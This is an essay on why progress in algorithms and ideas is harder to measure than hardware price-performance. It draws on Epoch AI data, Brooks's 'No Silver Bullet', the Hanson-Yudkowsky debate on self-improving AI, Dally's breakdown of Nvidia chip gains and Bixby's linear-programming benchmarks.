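# Progress in Ideas and Software Compared with Progress in Hardware: Whether They Differ in Kind, and Why Conceptual Progress Is Hard to Measure

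## What is being compared, and why one side has a unit

Computing improves partly because machines get better and partly because people find better ways of using them. Gains from better machines are easy to state as numbers. To compare two AI chips, a buyer can divide the operations each performs per second by its price. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Nobody can do the same calculation for hypertext, the system of links between documents that the web is built on, or for a programming abstraction such as the function, which lets a programmer write a piece of code once and then call it by name. Few people doubt that both were large advances, but there is no agreed way to measure how large.

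Conceptual progress is improvement in ideas, including algorithms, abstractions, designs, and knowledge of which problems to work on. Hypertext and the function are examples. Algorithmic progress is the part of conceptual progress that reduces the computation needed for the same result, and it is the part for which researchers regularly publish numbers.

### The hardware side

Hardware price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar buys, at a fixed numerical precision. The condition about precision matters because a chip can multiply short, coarse numbers faster than long, exact ones, and without it a manufacturer could claim a gain just by rounding more. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses a plain version of the measure: calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, for the graphics processors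 (GPUs) that developers used to train major AI models. Epoch AI looks instead at everything that buyers purchased in a given quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

Performance in this formula means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the annual rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, gives the same rate.

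Moore's law is the observation that the density of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It concerns density, not price, though people often use the name loosely for hardware improvement in general. Doubling every two years compounds to about an 11-fold increase over seven years. Two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), compared progress in algorithms with this figure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

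The hardware figure is rougher than it looks. Epoch AI takes performance from specification sheets, but performance on real workloads also depends on memory, networking and software. It uses one representative price for most chips, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. Growth was also uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as spending shifted to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

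The dollar in the denominator is also a market price, which can change for reasons unrelated to engineering. During the 2026 memory shortage, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that large customers would pay the higher prices from early 2027, and Ferreira (2026) described in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* how manufacturers raised prices months after customers had signed contracts. Epoch AI's series would miss much of this because it covers the price of the chip module, not the whole server. For server buyers, price-performance fell even though no chip became slower. People disagree about which numbers to put into the formula, but hardly anyone disputes the formula itself.

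### Three things that people call software progress

On the software side the trouble starts earlier, because the phrase covers at least three different things.

One kind of progress in ideas and software is getting the same result with less computation. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to match its accuracy. A ratio suits this case well because both quantities are counts of operations.

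Another kind of progress is getting results that nobody could get before. Hernandez and Brown thought this was probably the larger part of progress, and said that their figure of 44 did not include it. No system before AlexNet had reached its accuracy, so there was no earlier amount of computation to compare with. One can instead estimate how much computation an older method would have needed to match a new result. They guessed that scaling up a 2013 game-playing system to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more computation, or worse. For brute-force search, which is older still, they said the comparison gives "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning." *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, sets aside a category of changes to language models as not really quantifiable as efficiency: training on human preferences,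 long reasoning before an answer, the handling of images as well as text, tools and interfaces.

Progress in software can also make programmers' work easier. A good abstraction can cut the time a person needs to write, read and repair a program, even if the machine does as much work as before or more. The natural unit is hours of human work, and for a fixed task one could in principle divide the old hours by the new. But people learn as they go, and better tools change which programs they attempt. Output is easier to count. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This roughly fourfold rise concerns only one codebase, depends on a judgment about what counts as very high effort, and does not separate the effect of better tools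 from changes in the people or the project.

Only savings in computation give a clear ratio. Hypertext, for example, saved almost no computation, so its contribution would be about zero on a measure of efficiency, or negative if the measure counted the extra work of following links.

### Compute, loss and scores

Most of the numbers in this field come from language models, and they rest on three quantities.

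A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training means running text through the function and repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is an amount, unlike the FLOP per second in a chip's specification, which is a rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip price-performance grows about 1.5-fold a year, so most of that growth must come from developers using more chips for longer.

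Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text after the first and usually longest stage of training. The error for each piece is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If that probability was one in eight, the error is ln 8, or about 2.1; if it was one in four, the error is about 1.4. Perplexity reverses the logarithm, giving 8 and 4 in these two cases. Because text is never fully predictable, loss has a floor, which varies with the collection of text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 1.9 for the web text used in that paper.

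Benchmark scores come from fixed sets of test problems. They are closer to what people care about than loss is, but harder to do arithmetic with. Hernandez and Brown point out that improving from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than improving from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points, because the first removes nearly all the remaining errors and the second removes not quite half. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly avoids this problem by statistically inferring a single score from a model's results on many benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. ECI scores can't be meaningfully divided, so a two-point lead can't be converted into how many times more able one model is than another.

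Scores can also change without a corresponding change in loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, arguing that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well and that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives a first estimate of how much this matters. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, ECI scores rose about half as fast with perplexity held constant as they did at the open-weight frontier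 (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov says it is uncertain whether the same holds for the leading closed models. If it does, tracking loss alone would miss much of their improvement.

### Turning an idea into a ratio

The standard way to give an algorithmic idea a size is the compute-equivalent gain. Let C_old(L) be the training compute that the old method needs to reach a loss L, and C_new(L) the compute that the new method needs for the same loss. Then

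compute-equivalent gain = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 3.0 after 10²¹ operations and the new one after 2 × 10²⁰. The gain is 5, meaning that at that loss the new idea helps as much as five times the training compute.

The measure can use a benchmark score instead of loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements that developers add after initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They took a model trained with compute C and measured its score with and without the improvement. They then estimated the compute C′ that an unimproved model would have needed to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C.

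This gain is a decent unit for many purposes, but it depends on L. If, in the same example, the old method needs 10²³ operations to reach a loss of 2.6 and the new one needs 5 × 10²¹, the gain becomes 20, though neither method has changed. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect in practice when they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTM. They measured a gain of 7.9 at one loss threshold and 29 at a lower one.

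The choice of task matters at least as much. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and nothing on many. It is unclear which of these figures measures the size of the idea. The direction of the comparison can matter too. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho asks whether one should measure the extra compute that 2020 algorithms need to match those of 2024, or the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching those of 2020. With equal starting budgets, these two measures, which people often treat as the same, compare compute requirements at different levels of performance. They are sure to agree only if the ratio between those requirements is the same at every level.

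One can also reverse the question, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does, and ask how much more capable models become at a fixed training budget. The answer is then in points on a capability scale, with all the difficulties of such points.

If the old method levels off before it reaches L, no amount of compute will get it there, so C_old(L) does not exist and the ratio is undefined. This is the problem of results that nobody could get before, stated formally.

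Even where the ratio exists, it has no unit of its own and measures an idea only by the arithmetic the idea saves. Researchers can therefore multiply it by actual training compute to get what they call effective compute. Hernandez and Brown did this for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase, a figure they called speculative.

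Gains from hardware and gains from ideas are not always easy to separate. Byrnes's essay discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, fitting the code to the machines 2.5, and better data 8. Only the hardware factor is based on a published trend; the rest are guesses that multiply to the right total. Some gains could also be counted as either hardware or ideas. When a new chip handles lower-precision numbers quickly, and engineers then rework the training to tolerate them, the saving depends on both the chip and the idea.

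### Two questions, and what hangs on them

Progress in ideas and progress in hardware may differ in kind, or they may only look different because hardware comes with a price list. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a version of this question in 2008. Chips are products of ideas too. Hernandez and Brown quote economists who found that keeping up the doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If we had only a list of the ideas in chip design, that progress might look as shapeless as progress in programming does.

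Conceptual progress could be hard to measure because data are scarce, which more experiments would fix. Or there may be no single quantity to measure, in which case better data would only show more precisely how much the measures disagree.

Forecasts of AI improving AI depend on both answers. In a self-improvement loop, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. Hardware can contribute to this loop only slowly, because a large data center takes about two years to build by Epoch AI's estimate, whereas better software can run on existing chips. Forecasts of a sudden acceleration therefore depend mainly on software, and in particular on the returns to research, r, which is the percentage gain in software efficiency that follows from 1% more cumulative research effort. In the usual model, as Ho (2026) explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the loop speeds up if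 r is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Estimating r from the historical record requires knowing how fast software efficiency has been improving, and an error in that figure carries over to r. The ranges around published estimates stretch from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. If much of the measured gain came from using a few old ideas at ever larger scale, AI researchers without more chips could not simply repeat it. If the important advances were ones that no ratio records, r leaves them out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically, and they give AI systems speeding up AI research as an example of what could cause the acceleration.

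## Theoretical arguments for and against a difference in kind

The claim that software can't improve the way hardware does is much older than forecasts of AI improving AI. By the 1980s, managers had watched the price of computing collapse and were hoping for the same from software. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, predicted that no single technology or management method would bring a tenfold gain within a decade in programmers' productivity, or in the reliability or simplicity of their software. He thought the difficulty came from the nature of programs, so he didn't expect it to go away.

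### Brooks's ceiling

Brooks divided the difficulty of programming into essential and accidental difficulty. Essential difficulty lies in deciding which data the program keeps, how they relate, what the algorithms do and how the parts call one another. Accidental difficulty comes from the means of writing the program, such as awkward languages, slow machines and long waits for a turn on the computer. ("Accidental" is meant in Aristotle's sense of not belonging to a thing's nature.) Better tools remove accidental difficulty, but Brooks argued that they can't reduce the essential kind, because a program's conceptual structure is the same in any notation.

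This gives a ceiling. If a is the accidental share of the total effort, then removing all of it leaves 1 − a of the work, and

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

The ceiling on the gain from tools is 2 if half the effort is accidental and 10 if nine tenths is. Tools can therefore give more than a tenfold gain only if more than nine tenths of the effort is accidental, which Brooks doubted. He believed conceptual work already took most of the time, which would put the ceiling below 2. He did expect steady effort on many fronts to add up to a tenfold gain eventually, but much of that would have to come from tackling the essential part by buying programs instead of writing them, trying out prototypes, and training great designers.

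He interpreted the history of programming the same way. High-level languages, which free programmers from handling the machine's bits and registers, had by most estimates raised productivity at least fivefold. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer interactively, had ended waits so long that programmers forgot what they had been thinking. The gains from both were limited, because a language can at most supply every construct the programmer thinks in, and people don't notice improvements in response time below about a tenth of a second.

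Brooks considered hardware the anomaly. Its price-performance had improved by six orders of magnitude in thirty years, doubling about every year and a half, and he knew of no other technology with such a record. He credited the change from assembling computers out of parts to manufacturing them by a continuous process. He also saw a difference in how hardware and software grow. A bigger building or computer largely repeats the same elements, but programmers turn similar parts of a program into one subroutine, so each addition is new and interacts with what is already there. An engineer who improves the transistor improves every transistor on the chip, while programs have no standard part that a programmer could improve in the same way.

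### Luu's reply

In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the programmer Dan Luu replied that nobody in 1986 could have known the value of a. Measuring how much of programming is accidental requires counting the problems that people never attempt because their tools make them hopeless, and those problems don't come to mind. Luu gives an example from work, a query over data about how a company's software uses its machines. The query needs about a year of one processor's time, and a cluster of computers finishes it in minutes. Luu estimates that matching this speed in 1986 would have taken about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and by one count only 27 ever existed. No consumer software company would have thought of running such a query. Luu puts the essential part of such work below 1% even now, which would raise the ceiling from 2 to more than 100.

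Luu also examines the kinds of tools whose gains Brooks had thought nearly exhausted. More than a decade after Brooks wrote, the Windows 2000 team of about 5,000 people could merge only 100 changes into the program on a good day, because their version-control system couldn't handle separate branches and they had to merge copies by hand. Luu thinks that better tools and faster tests could have sped this up at least tenfold. Brooks had expected little from faster workstations, since programmers would still spend most of the day thinking even if their machines were ten times faster. Luu answers that faster machines also change which tools are practical to write. ggplot, a library for drawing charts, uses so much computing time that nobody would have built it for a slow computer.

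Neither Luu nor Brooks measured the accidental share of software work. Luu recalls recent tasks and imagines doing them with old tools, but nobody timed either version. Brooks wrote in 1995 that the share was a question of fact that measurement could in principle settle, but he offered only his opinion that it was about half or less.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which tasks the ratio covers. Suppose a payroll program took ten weeks to write in 1986, five of them spent on accidental work. No tool can make that job more than twice as fast. But a data query that takes an hour in 2020 might have taken a thousand hours with the tools of 1986, which is a thousandfold gain. Both figures can be right, and nobody in 1986 would have included the query in the sample. Estimates of algorithmic progress can likewise differ depending on whether people measure forward from the old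 methods or back from the new ones.

Even Brooks's more careful claim, about any *single* development, requires a way to count developments, and Luu objects that nobody can say what counts as one. A text-searching library does the same job whether a firm buys it or gets it bundled with a programming language. Yet Brooks classed buying software as an attack on essential difficulty and better languages as an attack on accidental difficulty. A distinction that depends on how software is packaged is a weak basis for a permanent difference between software and hardware. Brooks's remark about repetition holds up better, since it doesn't depend on an estimate of *a*.

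### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Brooks asked how much tools help programmers. In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what happens when better tools help people make better tools. Their blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), concern whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours.

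Hanson started from an imaginary company, UberTool, that would improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them again, and sell almost nothing until it could dominate most industries. He said that loops of mutually helpful tools are common but their gains usually run out quickly, and that only about three in human history had made a large and lasting difference to the growth of the world economy.

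Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 published a plan for using computers to raise human intelligence, partly by having a team build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Hanson thought it hard to imagine a better start for an UberTool. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

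Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are never enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. If he was right, hypertext itself accounts for only a small part of the advance credited to it, and most of the rest came from insights too small to list. Even a careful inventory of famous ideas would then be a poor measure of conceptual progress.

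Yudkowsky accepted the history but explained it differently, arguing that too little of the gain went back into making further gains. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the intellectual labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, then cutting and pasting on a screen would give a 2% improvement instead of the 20% he expected, because writers would still have to find good arguments in their heads. A small team also takes most of its technology from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, then making its own people 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only half a per cent.

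Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that a modern office worker was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong thing to look at, because a computer can make someone vastly faster at difficult integrals without making that person much better at inventing the next computer.

The two explanations are compatible, and Engelbart's case isn't enough to distinguish between them. Yudkowsky made up his percentages to illustrate how the leak works. Because Engelbart's team lost its funding, its history is only limited evidence of what such a loop does with continued funding.

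### Compilers and EURISKO

Yudkowsky used optimizing compilers as a clearer example of a self-improvement loop that stops. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the translated program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can make itself faster by compiling its own code. But an ordinary compiler makes the same changes however fast it runs, so a second pass produces the same result as the first, with no further gain.

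He then supposed a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried everything, so that a faster one finds more improvements. Let the original find improvements worth 20%. The new compiler gets 1.2 times as much done in the same time, so it finds improvements worth 1.2 × 20%, or 24%. A compiler that is 24% faster finds 24.8%. In general,

next speed = 1 + 0.2 × current speed

and the speeds 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and so on approach 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added. Yudkowsky used the letter k for this kind of fraction, borrowing from nuclear chain reactions, which die out when each fission sets off fewer than one more. The 20% is his illustration, not a measured gain from a real compiler, and he called the assumption of proportional returns unrealistic. With these numbers the loop is perfectly real, and it adds five percentage points to what a single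 pass would have given.

EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer to improving the way it improved. It applied rules of thumb to problems such as designing computer chips and fleets for a war game called Traveller, in which it became champion without having played a human before. It also had rules for proposing new rules, and could apply these to themselves. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. By Lenat's account, most of the conceptual effort went into finding a notation in which a rule could usefully change itself without breaking. The improvements later stopped. Lenat helped by pruning bad rules, but eventually he couldn't push the program any further.

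Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of the possibilities. In his view, its changes to itself were either blind or the product of simple procedures, so too few of them led to further changes. Readers pointed out that Lenat had his own explanation for the slowdown, which led him to start Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge store of everyday knowledge. Hanson's view was closer to Lenat's. He argued in the debate that a good design fed with raw data wouldn't produce human-level intelligence, because an AI would also have to inherit large parts of what people already know. A single program that needed its inventor's help can't show who was right, but it does count against the simplest hope, that a system will take off once it can rewrite its own rules.

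In a short exchange among the commenters, one said that computers help build better computers and editors, the programs in which people write code, help build better editors. Another replied that editors don't help much, because a significantly better editor requires better concepts, and once somebody has those, a moderately good editor is enough to write it with. Brooks's ceiling applies to this loop too, since each round of better tools speeds up the typing but not the thinking. The same commenter added that nobody had the faintest idea how to automate coming up with better concepts. That remark was about 2008, and the argument holds only as long as the remark remains true.

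### Researchers who run on their own chips

Chip-making looks like a better candidate for a strong loop, since chip engineers work on computers full of earlier chips. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a test based on an analogy with investing. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest has raised his income once, while someone who reinvests it has a feedback loop. Adding $10,000 to the account and watching whether later growth changes would distinguish the two cases. The equivalent test for Intel is to imagine how much Moore's law would slow down if its engineers had only computers from 1998, or speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed in boxes so that they could use them but not learn from them. Taking 18 months as the normal doubling time, Yudkowsky guessed that it would change to something like 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer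 ones.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought his guess was badly wrong. One objected that engineers have to simulate a modern chip before making it, to find logical errors and check its performance, and that 1998 hardware couldn't simulate the research chips of 2008. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use clusters of old machines and hardly notice the cost. Jed, a former Intel employee who had spent two years in process engineering, answered that few people could write software that spread such work efficiently over many processors. He thought that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power.

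Jed estimated the effects on chip design and manufacturing separately. He thought that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, but he assumed they wouldn't speed up development of the manufacturing process at all, because much of that work consists of physical experiments. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so Intel would have spent the extra computing power on stranger designs. Jed said he was thinking aloud, but he knew the work first-hand, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how much Intel relied on physical simulation.

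To show what a strong loop would look like, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design. Let t be calendar time, y the research time that the researchers experience, and s the speed of chips. Moore's law makes s grow exponentially with research time. For human researchers, research time and calendar time are the same, and s = eᵗ. For researchers on chips, research time passes at the speed of the chips:

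dy/dt = s = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and y goes to infinity when t reaches C. In steps, chips first double in speed after 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of research take 9 calendar months, and the 18 after that take 4.5. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … is 36 months. (If the researchers speed up continuously instead of at each doubling, as in the equation, it is about 26.) If these researchers had chips from six doublings ahead, progress in calendar time would speed up 64-fold. By Yudkowsky's test this is a strong loop, though he said that the scenario wasn't realistic and that nobody gets infinite computation.

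Hanson objected that the model was "extremely stark" and left out elements that even the simplest standard growth models usually include. He also noted that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without any acceleration. Neither of them worked out how much the omissions matter, but two of the missing elements are easy to add.

One reason the explosion might not happen is that research gets harder. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the work grows as fast as the researchers speed up, so every doubling still takes 18 calendar months and there is no explosion. But the number of researchers behind Moore's law rose 18-fold over some twenty doublings, which suggests that each doubling takes only about 16% more research than the last. At that rate, the total comes to about 43 months, compared with 36 if research got no harder, so on this rough estimate harder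 research alone wouldn't stop the loop.

Factories matter more because they can limit how short the doubling time gets. Suppose that 6 of the 18 months go into building and adjusting equipment, and that this part never gets faster, while the rest halves with each doubling. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching 6 but never falling below it. Chips would still improve very quickly by present standards. Yudkowsky avoided this limit by assuming that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips, and he noted that if these were the bottleneck, their rate of progress would have to go into the equation instead. Modern models of the self-improvement loop are largely attempts to estimate such terms.

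### Chips are made of ideas too

The most serious objection to a difference in kind is that the engineers in the Intel test were having ideas, just as programmers do. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gives figures that support this objection in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), which breaks down twelve years of improvement in the company's AI chips. In 2012, one chip could perform about 4 trillion operations per second of the simple kind needed to run a trained model. By 2024, the figure was 20,000 trillion, a gain of about 5,000-fold.

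| Source of the gain | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that each do more work | 12.5 |
| Finer manufacturing process | 3 |
| Skipping zeros in the model (sparsity) | 2 |
| Larger chip area | 2 |

The factors multiply to 4,800. Only the factor of 3 comes from smaller transistors, which are what most people think of as hardware progress. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, smaller transistors account for about an eighth of the total, while shorter numbers, better instructions and sparsity account for nearly four fifths.

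The factor of 12.5 shows how much an idea can improve a chip without changing its transistors. Before doing any arithmetic, a chip has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. By Dally's figures, this takes about 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a simple multiply-and-add. Nvidia's engineers introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and the overhead fell to 22%. This is much like a programmer moving a slow step out of a loop.

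Shorter numbers help because they let a given area of chip perform more operations, as Epoch AI explains. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an account of an earlier talk by Dally, put this gain at sixteenfold, and the move to 4-bit numbers has since doubled it. Dally presumably has some interest in crediting design over manufacturing, which other companies do for Nvidia, but his figures would need a very large correction to show that manufacturing contributed more.

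On this view, hardware progress is conceptual progress that happens to be easy to measure. Measuring it still requires a choice about what counts as an operation. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the computational performance of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.3 years, which would be about a 37-fold gain over twelve years, compared with Dally's 5,000-fold. The chips and periods differ, but so does the choice of what to count. Dally counts each switch to shorter numbers as a gain, and without that factor the total falls from 4,800 to 150. People who use hardware figures therefore have to decide when two operations are the same, and people who compare algorithms face a similar decision about results.

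Progress in hardware and progress in algorithms may also share a cause. Hanson (2013), in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, observed that algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate within a factor of two of hardware's. He found this odd because huge companies develop hardware under tight coordination, while many small artisans, as he called them, develop algorithms by watching and copying one another. He considered several explanations, including that both are digital and that both fields use better software. He thought the best explanation was that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but lack the computing power to explore them. He later added that they might also already know better algorithms that are only an improvement on larger machines.

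Hanson predicted from this that progress would slow in serial algorithms but not in parallel ones, because processors had stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another while machines that do many steps at once kept improving. He didn't test the prediction. If he was right, an AI that could only rewrite algorithms would soon run short of computing power to try them on. The coincidence he noted applies only to problems where people measure computation, though, so it leaves out hypertext and programming abstractions.

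### Differences that remain

If chips are largely ideas, the remaining differences between hardware and software must arise after someone has the idea. One difference is in how they are copied. Brooks pointed out that the cost of software had always been in developing it, not replicating it, so n copies in use effectively multiply the developers' productivity by n. A chip design is just as easy to copy, but somebody has to manufacture every chip. Suppose engineers invent a chip that is twice as fast, and after a year these chips make up a fifth of a company's stock. The company has 20% more computing power than if all its chips were old. An algorithm that halves the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the speed of the whole stock as soon as programmers install it.

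The ease of copying ideas also helps explain why only hardware progress has a standard unit. Each chip is a separate object with a buyer, so it has a price, and its performance can be measured in operations per dollar. An idea that anyone can copy has no price that tracks its value. Yudkowsky asked in the debate whether Einstein had died with even 0.1% of the value he created. Better record-keeping therefore couldn't fully make up for the lack of prices for ideas.

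Fabrication delay is just as real, and its effect shows in the doubling times, which settled towards 6 months. A new algorithm needs no factory, but it does need testing, and for large AI models a test can occupy many chips for a long time. Software therefore has a shorter delay, but still has one. Jed's account of Intel suggests that chip design has the shorter delay, like software, and that chip manufacture has the longer one.

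Physical limits distinguish hardware from software less clearly, because algorithms have limits too. Engineers can see some of hardware's limits coming. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit, so the largest factor in Dally's table can't keep growing in the same way for long. For algorithms, every task takes some minimum number of operations, but for most tasks nobody knows the minimum. This makes forecasts of software progress less certain, but it isn't a reason to make them higher.

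Brooks's point about repetition implies that AI software is more like hardware than like ordinary programs. A neural network consists of a few kinds of operation repeated billions of times, so an improvement to one kind helps everywhere that operation is used, as a better transistor does. Algorithmic progress in AI may therefore be unusually fast and easy to measure, which would make it a poor guide to progress in other kinds of software.

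For measurement, it matters most whether an idea changes the goal as well as the speed. An optimizing compiler must preserve a program's behaviour, so speed is a fair measure of what it adds. But Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding what to build, and that clients couldn't specify it fully until they had tried a version. He described the spreadsheet as obvious in retrospect yet late to appear. People soon used it for jobs that would once have needed a custom program, and for others nobody had planned.

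One of Yudkowsky's readers, a professional programmer, raised the same difficulty about self-improving AI. An AI trying to improve its memory system might write one that stores more but retrieves it more slowly, and it would need some measure to decide whether the new system was better. Yudkowsky answered that a well-designed AI would value its memory by how much it contributed to the AI's other tasks, and would use a single internal measure of expected benefit for all of them. This would give an agent with settled goals the missing unit. Programmers, companies and users have no such shared measure, and a good idea often changes what they want.

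New hardware also changes people's goals. Luu's query became thinkable partly because computing got cheap. But an operation per second means the same thing whatever people use it for, so hardware progress can still be measured after goals change. A compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated without an older way of reaching the same result, and there was none for much of what people did with spreadsheets.

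## Old and new algorithms run on the same problems

Where an older way of doing a job exists and somebody has kept the program, researchers can run it again. They pick a problem with an exact answer, so that the old and new programs give the same result and only the time differs. Running the old program on an old and a new computer gives the gain from hardware. Running both programs on the new computer gives the gain from algorithms. If T(program, machine) is the running time, the two gains multiply to the total:

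T(old, old) / T(new, new) = [T(old, old) / T(old, new)] × [T(old, new) / T(new, new)]

Suppose a job took 100 hours with an old program on an old machine. On a new machine, the old program takes 5 hours and a new program takes 6 minutes. Hardware then contributed a factor of 20 and algorithms a factor of 50, for a total speedup of 1,000.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The best-known result of this kind comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan when the cost and all the limits are weighted sums. An example is finding the cheapest production schedule that fills every order without exceeding any machine's capacity. The blog post *big problems with big iron* (2011) quotes an estimate by the mathematician Martin Grötschel for one production-planning model. The model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003.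 Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 in this 43-million-fold speed-up to faster processors and a factor of roughly 43,000 to better algorithms.

The 82 years is an estimate based on a shorter run, reported in slides by Bixby (2015), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Robert Bixby worked on CPLEX, a commercial program (or solver) for such problems, and later on its rival Gurobi. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a Pentium 4, with a model of about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. It took 29.8 days. The 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for the slower computers of 1988, gives the 82 years.

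The factor of 1,000 is reasonable as an average. According to figures in the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), microprocessors' arithmetic speed grew 59% a year from 1988 to 2004, or roughly 1,000-fold overall. But an ordinary computer of 1988 might not have had enough memory to hold this model.

The model was also unusually favourable to algorithms. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports average speedups over a whole test set from 1988 to 2004 of about 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. The famous model therefore gained about 13 times as much from algorithms as the average model did. Even on average, though, algorithms contributed about twice as much as hardware.

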